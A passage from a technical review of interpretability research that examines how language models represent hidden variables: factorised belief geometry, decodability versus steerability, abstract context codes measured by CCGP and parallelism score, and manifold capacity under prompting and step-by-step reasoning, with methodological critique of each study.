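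The count was informative only because theory had supplied both predictions. In a language model, 11 components could mean five factors with two dimensions each, one factor with eleven, or a few outlier units. The variance beyond the 95% threshold could also contain weak product terms, as in the raised code.

The structure was already visible in the token embedding, the table of vectors that encode the input tokens. After training, these vectors extended appreciably along about 12 directions, the number needed to code the sub-tokens separately (two for each set of three and three for each set of four).

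In a second experiment, the factors formed a chain in which the sub-tokens of earlier factors influenced how later factors evolved. The factors were no longer independent overall, but they were still independent given the tokens, so a factorised code still lost no information. The network again needed about 10 components.

### Varying one factor at a time

A small total number of dimensions does not show that each factor has its own subspace, so Shai and colleagues looked for the subspaces with a vary-one procedure. They fixed the sub-token sequences of four factors, ran many sequences of the fifth, and subtracted the average activation vector, leaving only the variation due to the fifth. They repeated this for many settings of the other four, pooled the results, and found the principal components.

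Pooling over the other factor makes this a test of the code's format, much like the parallelism score. In the joint code $(p, q, pq)$, changing $p$ moves the activity in the direction $(1, 0, q)$, which depends on $q$. Pooled over many values of $q$, these directions span a plane. In the factorised code, changing $p$ always moves the activity along a single direction.

In the trained network, capturing 95% of the variance for each factor separately took a total of 14 components, compared with 12 for all the vary-one data together. In the untrained network, the separate total was far larger than the combined number, so the factors shared most of their directions.

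Similar totals do not establish that the subspaces are perpendicular, although Shai and colleagues treat additivity as equivalent to orthogonality. Two lines at an angle of 10 degrees also span two dimensions. Their second test does measure angles. For two subspaces with smaller dimension $d$ and principal angles $\theta_i$ between them,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

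The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces, 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger, and 0.25 for two lines at 60 degrees. It fell substantially during training for all ten pairs of factors, but only for the first two components of each factor. Those two components were enough to recover most of each factor's belief geometry.

Two random planes in a 120-dimensional space have an average overlap of only about 0.017, so a small overlap is expected by chance. The contrast with untrained networks, where the factors overlapped substantially, is stronger evidence.

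The vary-one procedure requires a generator that can hold each factor fixed separately. Even in the chain experiment, fixing one factor would have affected others. The researchers propose using regression weights to identify subspaces in such cases. They say that finding factorised subspaces without knowing the factors will require new, unsupervised tools.

### Noise that links the factors

Shai and colleagues then made the factorised code lossy by replacing each token, with probability $\varepsilon$, by a random other token. Suppose the first factor is very unlikely to emit sub-token 2, but the next token contains it. That token is probably noise, so it is also poor evidence about the other four factors. But if the first factor did emit sub-token 2, the token was genuine and the rest of it is reliable. Beliefs about the factors therefore become correlated, which separate beliefs about each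 factor cannot represent.

They trained networks at eight noise levels $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the number of components first fell to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. For $\varepsilon$ up to 0.05, the final variance spectrum was almost the same as without noise. At 0.1 and above, the networks gradually added dimensions and predicted better, but even at 0.5 the spectrum remained closer to the factorised prediction than to the joint one.

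The researchers interpret this as an inductive bias, meaning that the architecture and its training tend to produce factorised codes even when this makes predictions somewhat less accurate. The early phase may have a simpler explanation, because gradient descent often learns the strongest regularities first, and here each factor's own behaviour is more useful for prediction than the correlations between factors. Researchers could test this by designing a process in which the correlations matter more than the separate factors and checking whether the network still factorises first.

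The output may also favour a factorised final layer. A transformer computes a score for each token, and these scores match the logarithms of the token probabilities up to a constant. Without noise, a token's probability is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per factor. The ideal scores therefore vary along at most 12 directions and require no product terms. Noise adds a constant to the product, so the logarithm is no longer a sum and more directions become useful. This resembles Johnston and Fusi's finding that the dimensionality of the targets shapes the code.

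Shai and colleagues acknowledge that, in all their processes, each factor's belief corresponds one-to-one to its next sub-token probabilities. The results are therefore equally consistent with separate codes for the factors' hidden beliefs and with separate codes for their immediate predictions. Testing factors like the XOR process, where different beliefs give the same prediction, would help distinguish the two.

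### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has to keep its beliefs in a single hidden state, so it might have handled the factors differently from a transformer. Shai and colleagues trained two-layer plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, a gated type of recurrent network, on the five independent factors. Linear regression recovered all five factors from every network.

A plain network with 32 units needed about 10 components to explain 95% of the variance, like the transformer. With 64 units it needed about 16, and its spectrum no longer had a clear bend at 10. An LSTM's spectrum also lacked a clear bend, even with only 32 units. These networks were too small for the joint code, but a plain network with 256 units was large enough for it and still came closer to the factorised prediction.

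So the preference for few dimensions extends to recurrent networks, but less sharply, and the researchers leave open why.

### Can the beliefs be changed separately?

None of these experiments tested whether the networks use the subspaces. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) returned to the 2024 Mess3 network and found that the plane recovered by ordinary regression had almost no effect on the network's output.

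The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$ and $c_i$ its covariance with the belief, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\lambda_i + k},$$

where $k$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and is zero in ordinary regression. A component with variance 5 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.1. One with a variance of a millionth and a covariance of 0.00001 gets a weight of 10, although it hardly varies. With $k = 0.01$, the second weight drops to 0.001 and the first barely changes.

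Emneby and colleagues compared three ways of finding a plane for the belief. They then changed the activity along each plane and measured how far the network's predictions were from those the new belief implied.

| Plane found by | Decoding error | Error after steering | Variance in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.21 | 0.00000001 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
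| Training on the results of interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The plane that decoded best was the worst for steering, and it was almost perpendicular to the plane trained on interventions. But the network did have a belief plane that affected its output, and a penalised regression found a plane close to it. This makes the five-factor study's vary-one results more persuasive than its regressions, because the vary-one procedure picks out directions with high variance.

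The closest follow-up is *Beliefs in feedback* by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), who adapted the same code. Two of them had also worked on the five-factor study, so this is not a fully independent replication. The team trained transformers on processes where the latest output of each determines how the other behaves next. An observer who sees both outputs can still keep a separate belief about each process without losing information.

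In the largest test, up to five Mess3-based processes passed outputs around a ring. With three or more processes, the number of components in the final layer differed from the factorised prediction by at most one. The joint prediction was 2.5 to 11 times higher.

To test whether the network uses its encoded beliefs to predict the next token, they estimated how the final-layer vector changes with the belief about each process. They then replaced the belief about one process with a belief from another sequence and compared the network's next-token probabilities with the ideal ones for the new combination of beliefs. For a pair consisting of a Mess3 process and a two-state process, the edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original output and the ideal one. Partial edits shifted the predictions by correspondingly smaller amounts.

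Two pairs that included a different two-state process did worse. Three of the four possible edits closed 69% to 90% of the gap, and the fourth moved the output further from the ideal than no edit. The researchers do not know why.

All these edits came after the last layer, where only rescaling and the conversion to token scores remain. They show that the output depends on the separate beliefs, but not whether earlier layers use those beliefs to compute new ones.

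The subspaces were not orthogonal either. The directions in which activity changed with beliefs about different processes had overlaps of 0.13 to 0.58, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1. "Separate" here means that researchers can usually change one belief without disturbing the other, which is weaker than the orthogonality that Shai and colleagues predicted.

Ehrlich and colleagues also found that decodability is an easy test to pass in this kind of experiment. In one setup, a linear readout recovered the beliefs from an untrained network with an $R^2$ of at least 0.83, and training raised this to at least 0.998. The untrained network scored so high because the latest token alone reveals much about the hidden state, and even random vectors are enough to identify the token.

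The most informative experiment removed one process's outputs from the text, which makes beliefs about the two processes entangled. Explaining 95% of the variance in the ideal beliefs then takes about 22 components, up from 8. For the networks, the number rose from 16 on average to 27 or 28, with an increase in all ten comparisons. At an 80% threshold, however, there was no consistent difference.

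This result is hard to explain by the output alone. With one process hidden, only three tokens remain, so the next-token scores can vary along only two directions. The extra dimensions are consistent with the network tracking entangled beliefs, though some could be left over from earlier steps in the computation.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a three-layer transformer on a very similar five-factor process and recovered all the factors using an unsupervised method, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61. In the layer he examined, projections onto a few principal components often showed two or three factors at once, which he interprets as entanglement. This overlap is weak evidence against separate subspaces, because principal components with similar variances can mix directions from perpendicular subspaces.

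### Larger models

Tests on pretrained language models have mostly used one hidden process at a time. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 different HMMs, without further training. Once the models had seen enough letters to predict well, linear readouts recovered the belief states, with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing activity in the recovered subspace with values that fitted the context left predictions about as good as before, but using values for an unrelated belief made them much worse.

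The result does not hold for every model. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that beliefs were highly decodable from OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, but that interventions failed completely, even when the researchers replaced the whole residual vector.

Sequences of random letters are also far from ordinary language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers steered a language model according to a hidden process as it wrote ordinary-looking text, then trained transformers on that text. These transformers also developed belief geometry, although it was not the dominant structure in their activity. The researchers planted only one hidden variable and propose planting several at once as a next step, which would allow a test of factorisation in more natural text.

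## Do language models form an abstract code for a hidden rule?

Researchers can also compare language models with recordings from the human brain by giving models and people a task with a hidden variable. In 2024, Hristos Courellis and colleagues gave such a task to 17 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to monitor their seizures. *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's own account, reports recordings from more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas. The patients learned whether to answer "left" or "right" to each image, and whether a correct answer earned 5 or 25 cents. The correct answer and the reward both depended on a hidden context that changed without warning.

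When patients could infer the correct answers after a change, neurons in the hippocampus represented the context in an abstract format, with above-chance CCGP for both context and images. The team did not find this in any of the other areas it examined, including the medial frontal cortex, though Bernardi and colleagues had also found abstract context codes in prefrontal areas in monkeys. The hippocampal code appeared whether patients worked out the rules themselves or received verbal instructions.

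### The reversal task as text

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, turned this task into text. They replaced the images with four made-up words, drawn afresh for each session, so that the words' meanings could not help. In each context every word has one correct response and a reward of \$25 or \$5, and a change of context reverses all four responses. One possible assignment is:

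| Word | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| baf | left, \$25 | right, \$25 |
| teq | left, \$5 | right, \$5 |
| zir | right, \$25 | left, \$25 |
| dru | right, \$5 | left, \$5 |

Words that share a response in one context also share one in the other. The correct response is therefore the XOR of the context and the word's pair, as it was the XOR of stimulus and rule in the running example.

A session has up to 320 trials, split into 10 to 16 blocks of 15 to 32 trials, and the context changes after each block. The prompt lists each completed trial on its own line, such as "baf left \$25", and ends with the current word. Zeng and Wang then check which next token the model scores higher, "left" or "right".

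A model can do well for most of a block by finding the last line with the same word and copying its response. After a change of context, this strategy fails once for each of the four words. A model that tracks the context can do better, because once "baf left" becomes "baf right", it can conclude that the other three responses have changed too.

Zeng and Wang complete each line of the prompt with the correct response and its reward, whatever the model chose, so the prompt never contains the model's own mistakes. The clue to a new context is therefore a line that contradicts earlier lines. Zeng and Wang describe this as learning from negative feedback, but only people in the online version of the experiment saw that a wrong answer had earned them nothing.

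### Which sessions show inference?

To test for inference, Zeng and Wang looked at the first trial with a *different* word after each change. They labelled a session "inference present" if accuracy on these trials was significantly above 50%, and "inference absent" otherwise. Accuracy just before the changes also had to be above chance, as evidence that the model had learned the current responses.

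The test is strict for a single session. The 13 blocks give 12 changes and so 12 inference trials, and a model must get at least 10 of them right. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would pass only about a quarter of the time. In some sessions labelled "absent", the model may therefore have been inferring a good deal of the time.

The 11 open models, four Llama (1 to 70 billion parameters) and seven Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), each completed 30 sessions, and 328 of the 330 sessions entered the analysis. Inference was present in 16.2% of these, or about 53 sessions, and larger models tended to show it more often ($r = 0.83$ across the 11 models). Four proprietary models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, contributed another 27 sessions and showed inference more often than the open models.

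In sessions with inference, accuracy fell almost to zero on the first trial after a change, then recovered on the next inference trial to about 80% in models and over 90% in people. Zeng and Wang present this sharp recovery as a similarity between models and people, but they had selected the sessions for high accuracy on that inference trial.

People showed inference more often than the models did, but the comparison favours people. Zeng and Wang kept only the 41 of 58 human sessions with an overall accuracy of at least 80%, and they applied no such cut-off to the models. A person who relearns each word separately makes at least four errors in a block of about 23 trials, so their accuracy is at most 83% and a few more errors would exclude them, whereas someone who infers the change needs to make only one error per block.

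### The context code after the stimulus

Zeng and Wang took activation vectors from the open models at two moments in each trial: just before the current word, and just after it, when the model was about to answer. In the main analysis, they joined the vectors from all intermediate layers into one vector and used only trials the model answered correctly. Each combination of context, response and reward corresponds to one word in one context, so there are eight conditions and 35 balanced dichotomies, as in the monkey experiment.

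After the word appeared, only context, of the four dichotomies they singled out (context, response, reward and word pair), scored significantly higher on all three measures (decoding accuracy, CCGP and PS) in sessions with inference. Its CCGP was 0.666 in those sessions and 0.576 in the others. The response was also easier to decode in sessions with inference, but its directions were less parallel.

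To check more directly whether the context code carried over from one word to another, they then trained a decoder to tell the contexts apart using two of the words and tested it on other words. For comparison, they trained a decoder to tell two words apart in one context and tested it in the other.

| Measure after the word appeared | Context, inference absent | Context, inference present | Word identity, absent | Word identity, present |
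|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| CCGP | 0.754 | 0.850 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| PS | 0.407 | 0.495 | 0.966 | 0.954 |

The near-perfect scores for word identity are unsurprising because the vectors come from the position of the word itself, and the word has the same input vector in both contexts. The parallel directions could already exist in the input, as Yang and colleagues' theory allows, without the model learning anything about the task.

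Context CCGP is much higher in the word-pair analysis than in the eight-condition analysis, probably because the two split the data differently. The eight-condition analysis holds out one word from each context, and in 12 of its 16 splits these are different words. If the researcher holds out "baf" in context 1 and "teq" in context 2, the decoder sees "baf" only in context 2 during training. It can learn that "baf" indicates context 2, which is wrong for the held-out "baf" trials. In the word-pair analysis, both training words appear in both contexts, so neither word indicates the context.

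The word-pair results are good evidence that the context was more decodable in sessions with inference, but weaker evidence that its format changed. CCGP was only 0.034 below ordinary decoding accuracy in sessions without inference, and 0.012 below it in sessions with inference. In both kinds of session, most of the context information that a linear readout could recover also carried over to other words.

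A formula from Yang and colleagues helps separate the two effects. Suppose a readout for the context uses the line between the average activity in the two contexts for the training words. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, its error on the held-out words is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\,\mathrm{PS}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $d$ is the distance between the two contexts' averages for the held-out words, and $\sigma$ is the noise along the readout's direction. CCGP can therefore improve because the directions become more parallel or because the contexts move further apart relative to the noise.

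In sessions without inference, a PS of 0.407 and a CCGP of 0.754 imply that $d/2\sigma$ is about 1.7. If only PS had risen to 0.495, CCGP would have been about 0.80. Reaching 0.850 also requires better separation, with $d/2\sigma$ at about 2.1. This calculation is rough because it applies the formula to averages over many sessions and because Zeng and Wang used a different kind of linear decoder. But it suggests that about half of the improvement came from clearer separation of the contexts.

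### The context code before the stimulus

Just before the current word appeared, context CCGP was 0.884 in sessions without inference and 0.911 in sessions with it. So a model could have a context CCGP this high and still fail the test for inference. Zeng and Wang argue that the text history preserves all the earlier trials, which lets the model represent the context before the next word arrives. They think successful inference depends on organising this information into a more consistent direction, citing the rise in PS from 0.598 to 0.702.

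The high CCGP has a simpler explanation. Zeng and Wang sorted these vectors by the word that was about to appear, but the task chooses that word at random and the model has not read it yet. Their decoders identified the upcoming word at about chance level. Holding out one word is therefore much like holding out a random set of trials, so CCGP should be close to ordinary decoding accuracy. The decoding accuracies were 0.895 and 0.921, each about 0.01 above the corresponding CCGP.

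The same problem affects PS. If the activity does not depend on the upcoming word, the four context directions are four estimates of the same direction, and they differ mainly because each condition's average comes from a limited sample of trials. A higher PS would then mean that the contexts were further apart relative to the noise, not that the code generalised better across words. Sorting the vectors by the *previous* word, which the model has just read, would be a better test. Bernardi and colleagues similarly sorted the monkeys' neural activity before each image by the previous trial's reward and action.

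The context code also became less abstract after the word appeared. Zeng and Wang suggest that the model mixes the context with the information it needs to choose a response, which would fit the XOR structure of the task. When they removed the directions that coded the word, response and reward, the context's CCGP and PS partly recovered. Removing the same number of random directions did not have this effect. The drop in abstraction resembles the fall in context CCGP in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after an image appeared.

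### Do the two kinds of session differ in other ways?

The prompt always shows correct responses, so a model's mistakes cannot change the history it reads. Histories can still differ by chance, for example in block length. Using only correctly answered trials also creates a difference, because sessions without inference have more errors soon after a change of context. Their remaining trials therefore come later in the block on average, after more evidence about the context. That should make the context easier to decode in those sessions, so this difference is unlikely to explain their lower scores.

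Zeng and Wang also examined errors within sessions that showed inference. Context geometry was weaker on error trials than on correct ones, especially as measured by PS. They conclude that the context code is tied to success on individual trials. But errors are likely to cluster just after a change, when nearly all the recent lines still come from the old context. That history could explain both the errors and the weaker code. Comparing correct and incorrect answers at the same point after a change would help rule this out.

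Most trials in a session come well after a change, when the model has already seen every word in the current context and could answer by copying earlier responses. The session's CCGP mainly reflects these trials, while the label "inference present" depends on about a dozen trials near the changes. Training a decoder on late trials and testing it on the trials near the changes would show whether the context code updates as quickly as the behaviour does.

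Model size is a more serious confound. Larger models had more sessions with inference, and context was also easier to decode from their activations after the word appeared. Zeng and Wang shuffled the session labels across all 11 models in their significance tests, so part of the difference between session types may be a difference between large and small models. Comparing the two session types within one model, or shuffling labels only within each model, would avoid this. The difference did persist when they equalised the lengths of the activation vectors and when they removed the features most strongly related to single task variables.

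After a change of context, attention also became more concentrated on particular parts of the history, and this shift was larger in sessions with inference. The shift's correlation with context PS reached 0.44. A transformer can attend back to the line that contradicts the earlier ones, so the difference in behaviour may depend as much on how the model retrieves that line as on how it stores the context.

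### Differences between layers

Zeng and Wang divided each model's intermediate layers into lower, middle and upper thirds. After the word appeared, word identity scored highly in all three, while context scored highest in the upper third. In the word-pair analysis of that third, context CCGP was 0.814 without inference and 0.916 with it, and the corresponding PS values were 0.451 and 0.534. They compare the upper layers to the hippocampus and describe them as a specialised band for organising context.

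A gradual build-up would produce a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues proved that in a deep linear network, PS rises steadily from layer to layer if the last layer is more abstract than the inputs. The inverse hyperbolic tangent of PS increases linearly with depth, so if PS is 0 at the input and 0.8 at the last layer, it is 0.5 halfway through.

Zeng and Wang's measurements from before the word appeared fit this well. In sessions with inference, context PS across the three thirds was 0.226, 0.457 and 0.656. On the transformed scale, these values are 0.23, 0.49 and 0.79, which rise in nearly equal steps. The theory describes simple networks trained on those variables, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a maximum in the higher layers is weak evidence of a specialised band, and Yang and colleagues also found that PS increased with depth in an image transformer.

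The comparison with the brain adds little support for the idea that a language model holds the code in a specialised location. Courellis and colleagues found the code in one of six anatomically distinct brain areas, whereas every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* gives reason for caution about parallels between brains and language models in general. It audited three others in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and only a linear map of the world held up in every model. An apparent code for numerical magnitude reflected selection bias.

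### Training the behaviour and training the geometry

To go beyond correlation, Zeng and Wang retrained the open models in two ways. Both used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

The first way was to fine-tune the models to predict the responses and rewards in new sessions of the task. The made-up words in the test did not appear in training. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on the first inference trial after a change rose from 0.45 to 0.77. Across all intermediate layers, context CCGP rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and PS from 0.481 to 0.638. The fine-tuned models' average CCGP equaled that of the original models' sessions with inference.

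This shows that learning the task can make the context code more abstract. But fine-tuning trained the network directly on the correct responses, so other changes in the network could have improved its behaviour, with the change in geometry as a by-product. The same ambiguity arose when Ito and colleagues pretrained networks on parts of a task and found that PS and accuracy increased together.

The second way, which they call GeoStruct, trained only the geometry. For each of the three variables (context, response and reward), there are four ways to change its value while holding the other two fixed. Each gives a difference vector between two condition averages. In outline, the training minimised

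$$\sum_{v}\ \underset{i<j}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[1 - \cos(d_{v,i},\, d_{v,j})\right],$$

where $d_{v,1}$ to $d_{v,4}$ are the four difference vectors for variable $v$. The loss is zero when all four are parallel for every variable. It did not include the usual training to predict tokens.

The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Zeng and Wang then applied the loss to one third of the layers at a time. The table shows the resulting gain in accuracy alongside the original difference in context decoding between the two types of session, taken from the eight-condition analysis.

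| Layers | Context decoding in original models, absent → present | Accuracy gain from training geometry there |
|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.05, not significant |
| Middle third | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Higher third | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.21 |

Zeng and Wang consider the two depth profiles a match, but the middle layers do not fit. Context decoding there was the same in both types of session, yet training those layers helped almost as much as training the higher ones. One likely reason is that changes in the middle layers carry forward, since training them also made the context code in the higher layers more parallel. The most effective place to train a geometry therefore need not be the place where the original difference appeared. (In the lower layers, both decoding accuracies are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the increase is hardly evidence that the context became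 decodable.)

GeoStruct uses task supervision, because computing the difference vectors requires labels for the context, the correct response and the reward. The response term encourages a consistent difference between "left" and "right" trials just before the model answers, which could improve accuracy even if the context code had no effect. Training with one variable at a time, or with shuffled labels, would show which part of the loss matters.

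However, the loss never specifies which end of the response direction means "left", so accuracy could improve only if the rest of the model could already turn the more regular activity into the right word. This makes the result more informative than an ordinary gain from supervised training, and reasonable evidence that training for parallel directions can *cause* better inference.

This is much weaker evidence that the original models relied on such directions, because the additional weights may have created a new way to solve the task or strengthened one that the models rarely used. The degree of parallelism also did not predict how much inference improved. Training the higher layers with GeoStruct raised their PS to about 0.87 and accuracy by 0.21. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 0.32 with an average PS of 0.638, although that average covers all the intermediate layers.

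A more direct test would leave the weights unchanged. Just after a change of context, a researcher could move an original model's activity along the context direction and check whether its responses to all four words reversed. If they did, and an equally large move in a random direction did not reverse them, the model would be using the context direction. Even in animals, showing that a brain area is necessary does not by itself show that the format of its information matters. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in the ventral hippocampus* reports that mice need the ventral hippocampus to infer a hidden state, but losing the use of that area removes both the information in it and the way that information is arranged.

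### Consistent structure and performance in other studies

Other researchers have also found that representations vary less with context in models that perform better. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed language models some worked examples, then gave them descriptions of objects and asked for the matching words. For each set of examples, the researchers computed a representational similarity matrix, a table of how similar the activation vectors are for every pair of concepts.

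With more examples, Llama 3 70B's matrix converged on a stable pattern. Its correlation with the matrix for 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24, while accuracy rose from 79.5% to 89.5%. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.98 across the different numbers of examples. Models whose matrices were more like Llama 3 70B's also did better on a range of other language and reasoning tasks.

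These correlations have the same weakness as the comparison between Zeng and Wang's sessions. Additional examples could improve the matrix and the answers separately, and larger models tend to score higher on both. PS and CCGP also test whether a particular variable has a consistent direction. A stable similarity matrix does not show this, because it summarises all the relations between concepts at once.

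Yang and colleagues measured PS in an experiment with bilingual word pairs in Gemma 4, and they made the directions more parallel without retraining by removing one nonlinearity. But their probes test only what an outside readout can recover, not whether Gemma 4 itself would translate better with more parallel directions. Removing a nonlinearity that the model learned to depend on could easily make it translate worse.

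## What can the measures find when the task variables are only partly known?

Zeng and Wang could compute CCGP and PS because they designed the task and knew the context, response and reward on every trial. Researchers who study ordinary text usually know less. They may know only the class of each text, such as its sentiment, or have only the activations.

### How quickly dichotomies multiply

A researcher who has labelled conditions but doesn't know which variables matter can test every balanced dichotomy, as Bernardi and colleagues did with their eight digits. For $n$ conditions the number of balanced dichotomies is

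$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{n/2},$$

which is 3 for four conditions, 35 for eight, 6,435 for sixteen and about 300 million for thirty-two. Each extra binary variable doubles the number of conditions, so going from four variables to five turns a search through thousands of dichotomies into one through hundreds of millions. PS becomes expensive even sooner if the researcher tries every pairing of conditions. The 24 pairings per dichotomy for eight conditions become 40,320 for sixteen.

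Testing more dichotomies also produces more false positives. If a researcher tests 6,435 dichotomies and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 320 will pass even when the activity has no structure. Only four of the 6,435 are task variables, and the researcher still has to work out what any other high-scoring dichotomy means.

With open text, the search can't even begin, because there is no list of conditions from which to hold some out.

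### Manifold capacity when only the classes are known

Manifold capacity, which Chou and colleagues used to compare lazy and rich networks, can be computed when only the class labels are known. It is the number of classes divided by the critical dimension. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) defines the critical dimension as the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain separable with a probability of at least 0.5.

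The simplest case has one point per class. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of $P$ points in $N$ dimensions a hyperplane through the origin can produce, provided that the points have no special alignment:

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

When $P = 2N$, a hyperplane can separate exactly half of all $2^P$ labellings of $P$ points in $N$ dimensions. So $P$ points need about $P/2$ dimensions, and their capacity, $P/N$, is 2. If each class is a cloud of points, the hyperplane has to keep the whole cloud on one side, which takes more dimensions and lowers the capacity.

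In the approximation given earlier, $(1 + 1/R^2)/D$, raising the radius $R$ from 0.5 to 2 at a dimension $D$ of 10 cuts the capacity from 0.5 to 0.125. For small radii the formula is close to $1/(R\sqrt{D})^2$, which agrees with *Learning Efficient Coding of Natural Images with Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (2023), where capacity depends on $R\sqrt{D}$ as long as the centres of the clouds are only weakly correlated.

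Correlated centres make the radius misleading. $R$ is measured relative to a cloud's distance from the origin, so if all the centres share a large common component, every cloud has a small $R$, even though that component doesn't help separate the classes. Separability also depends on whether a cloud spreads towards the other classes or away from them. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) extends the theory to clouds with correlated centres and axes.

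Capacities from different studies are hard to compare because some researchers separate random halves of the classes, while others separate each class from the rest. The number of points also matters, since by Cover's count, separating 256 randomly labeled points takes about 128 dimensions and separating 512 takes about 256.

### How prompts change the geometry of classes

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) brought manifold capacity to language models. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues later used it in *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) to compare ways of getting a model to perform a task. They had one language model write 1,000 sentences, each with one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents (such as sarcastic or literal). Another, Llama 3.1 8B, then classified the test sentences. Its prompt either listed the categories or gave 1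 to 40 labelled examples. The researchers also trained soft prompts, which are vectors that take the place of words at the start of the input.

They measured capacity at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The results for sentiment were:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Capacity at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction listing the categories | Higher than with five or fewer examples | Higher than for the sentence alone |
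| A few labelled examples | Lower and very variable | Higher than with the instruction |
| Examples with consistently swapped labels | Low | Similar to correctly labelled examples |
| Soft prompt | Higher than with examples | Between the instruction and the examples |

Capacity is a poor predictor of which prompt works best. Prompts with different sets of five examples gave accuracies from below 0.1 to about 0.6, yet capacity in the final layer hardly changed. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the classes were separable even in the failed runs, but not along the directions the model's readout uses to score the possible answers.

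The worst runs scored below 0.2, the accuracy expected from guessing among five categories. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the top-scoring token was anything other than the correct category name, so some runs may have failed because the model didn't recognise the answer format. Scoring only the five category names would show how often this happened. As another test, Kirsanov and colleagues suggest training a separate readout on the same vectors and comparing its accuracy with the model's.

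The researchers also averaged the activation vectors over the tokens of each sentence. Examples made the sentiment classes more separable in the early and middle layers, while the instruction had little effect there. The improvement was about the same whether the examples' labels were correct, swapped or replaced with arbitrary letters, so it came from seeing similar sentences rather than from learning which label goes with which sentence. Soft prompts changed only the later layers.

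Because every sentence had three labels, the classes that the model was not asked about could also be measured. In the middle layers, examples of one task made the classes of the other two tasks more separable too. But at the last token in the late layers, more examples of one task made the other classes less separable. The clouds' dimension fell for both relevant and irrelevant classes, so dimension alone would not have revealed this difference. The difference came from how the axes of each cloud lined up with its centre. A study with only the sentiment labels would have missed that the topic and intent classes became less separable.

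Labelled classes also allow predictions about new ones. A related theory links the geometry of concept categories to how well a classifier can learn them from a few examples. Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) applied this theory to the layers of Llama 3 8B in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*.

### Separability during step-by-step reasoning

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) also tracked capacity over time, as models wrote out their reasoning. In one task, a model evaluated 256 nested logical expressions, each a tree of 31 AND, OR and XOR operations (nodes). Ministral 3 8B got 99.2% of the final answers right when it worked through the nodes in order, but only 59% when it had to answer immediately (chance is 50%).

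In the other task, the model read a paragraph about an applicant, compared details such as age and income with four thresholds, and combined the results to decide whether the applicant was eligible. It made no mistakes in 256 cases when it followed a fixed answer format. With freer wording, it got 83.2% of the decisions right.

The fixed format let the researchers compare the same stage of reasoning across all 256 problems. At each stage, they grouped the activation vectors by whether a given node was true or false. To find the critical dimension $N^*$, they reversed the sign of every vector in one class and took the cone $V$ that contains all positive combinations of the resulting vectors. If $t$ is a random Gaussian vector and $\Pi_V(t)$ the closest point to it in the cone, then

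$$N^* = \left\langle \lVert \Pi_V(t) \rVert^2 \right\rangle, \qquad \text{capacity} = \frac{2}{N^*}.$$

If the classes are easy to separate, the signed vectors point in similar directions and the cone is narrow. In the extreme case of a single ray, $N^*$ is 1/2 and the capacity is 4. For 256 points with random labels, $N^*$ is about 128 and the capacity is about 0.016.

In layer 20 of Ministral, the capacity for a node rose sharply just before the model wrote the node's value, then dropped almost to the random baseline. It rose again, though less, when the model used that value to work out the node above. The same pattern appeared in the eligibility task and in three other combinations of model and task, although some of those models made many more errors. Across the whole reasoning process, the participation ratio and TwoNN each gave a dimensionality of about 10. That number may be specific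 to this set-up, because the strict answer format removes much of the variation found in ordinary text.

The initial rise is unsurprising, because the model's activity has to separate "True" from "False" just before it writes one of them if it is to choose the right word. The later rise is more informative. To check that the model wasn't just preparing to write the earlier values again, the researchers made it replace them with asterisks, and the rise persisted.

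Another possible explanation is that the inputs become more separable merely because the model is preparing the result, which is correlated with each input in an AND or OR operation. Analysing only XOR operations would help test this, because neither input alone predicts the result. If the model were representing only the result, the directions for the left and right inputs should be similar, but Chun and colleagues found that they pointed slightly away from each other, which is some evidence against this explanation. Each direction was also consistent across the tree, which suggests that the model applied the same procedure at different nodes.

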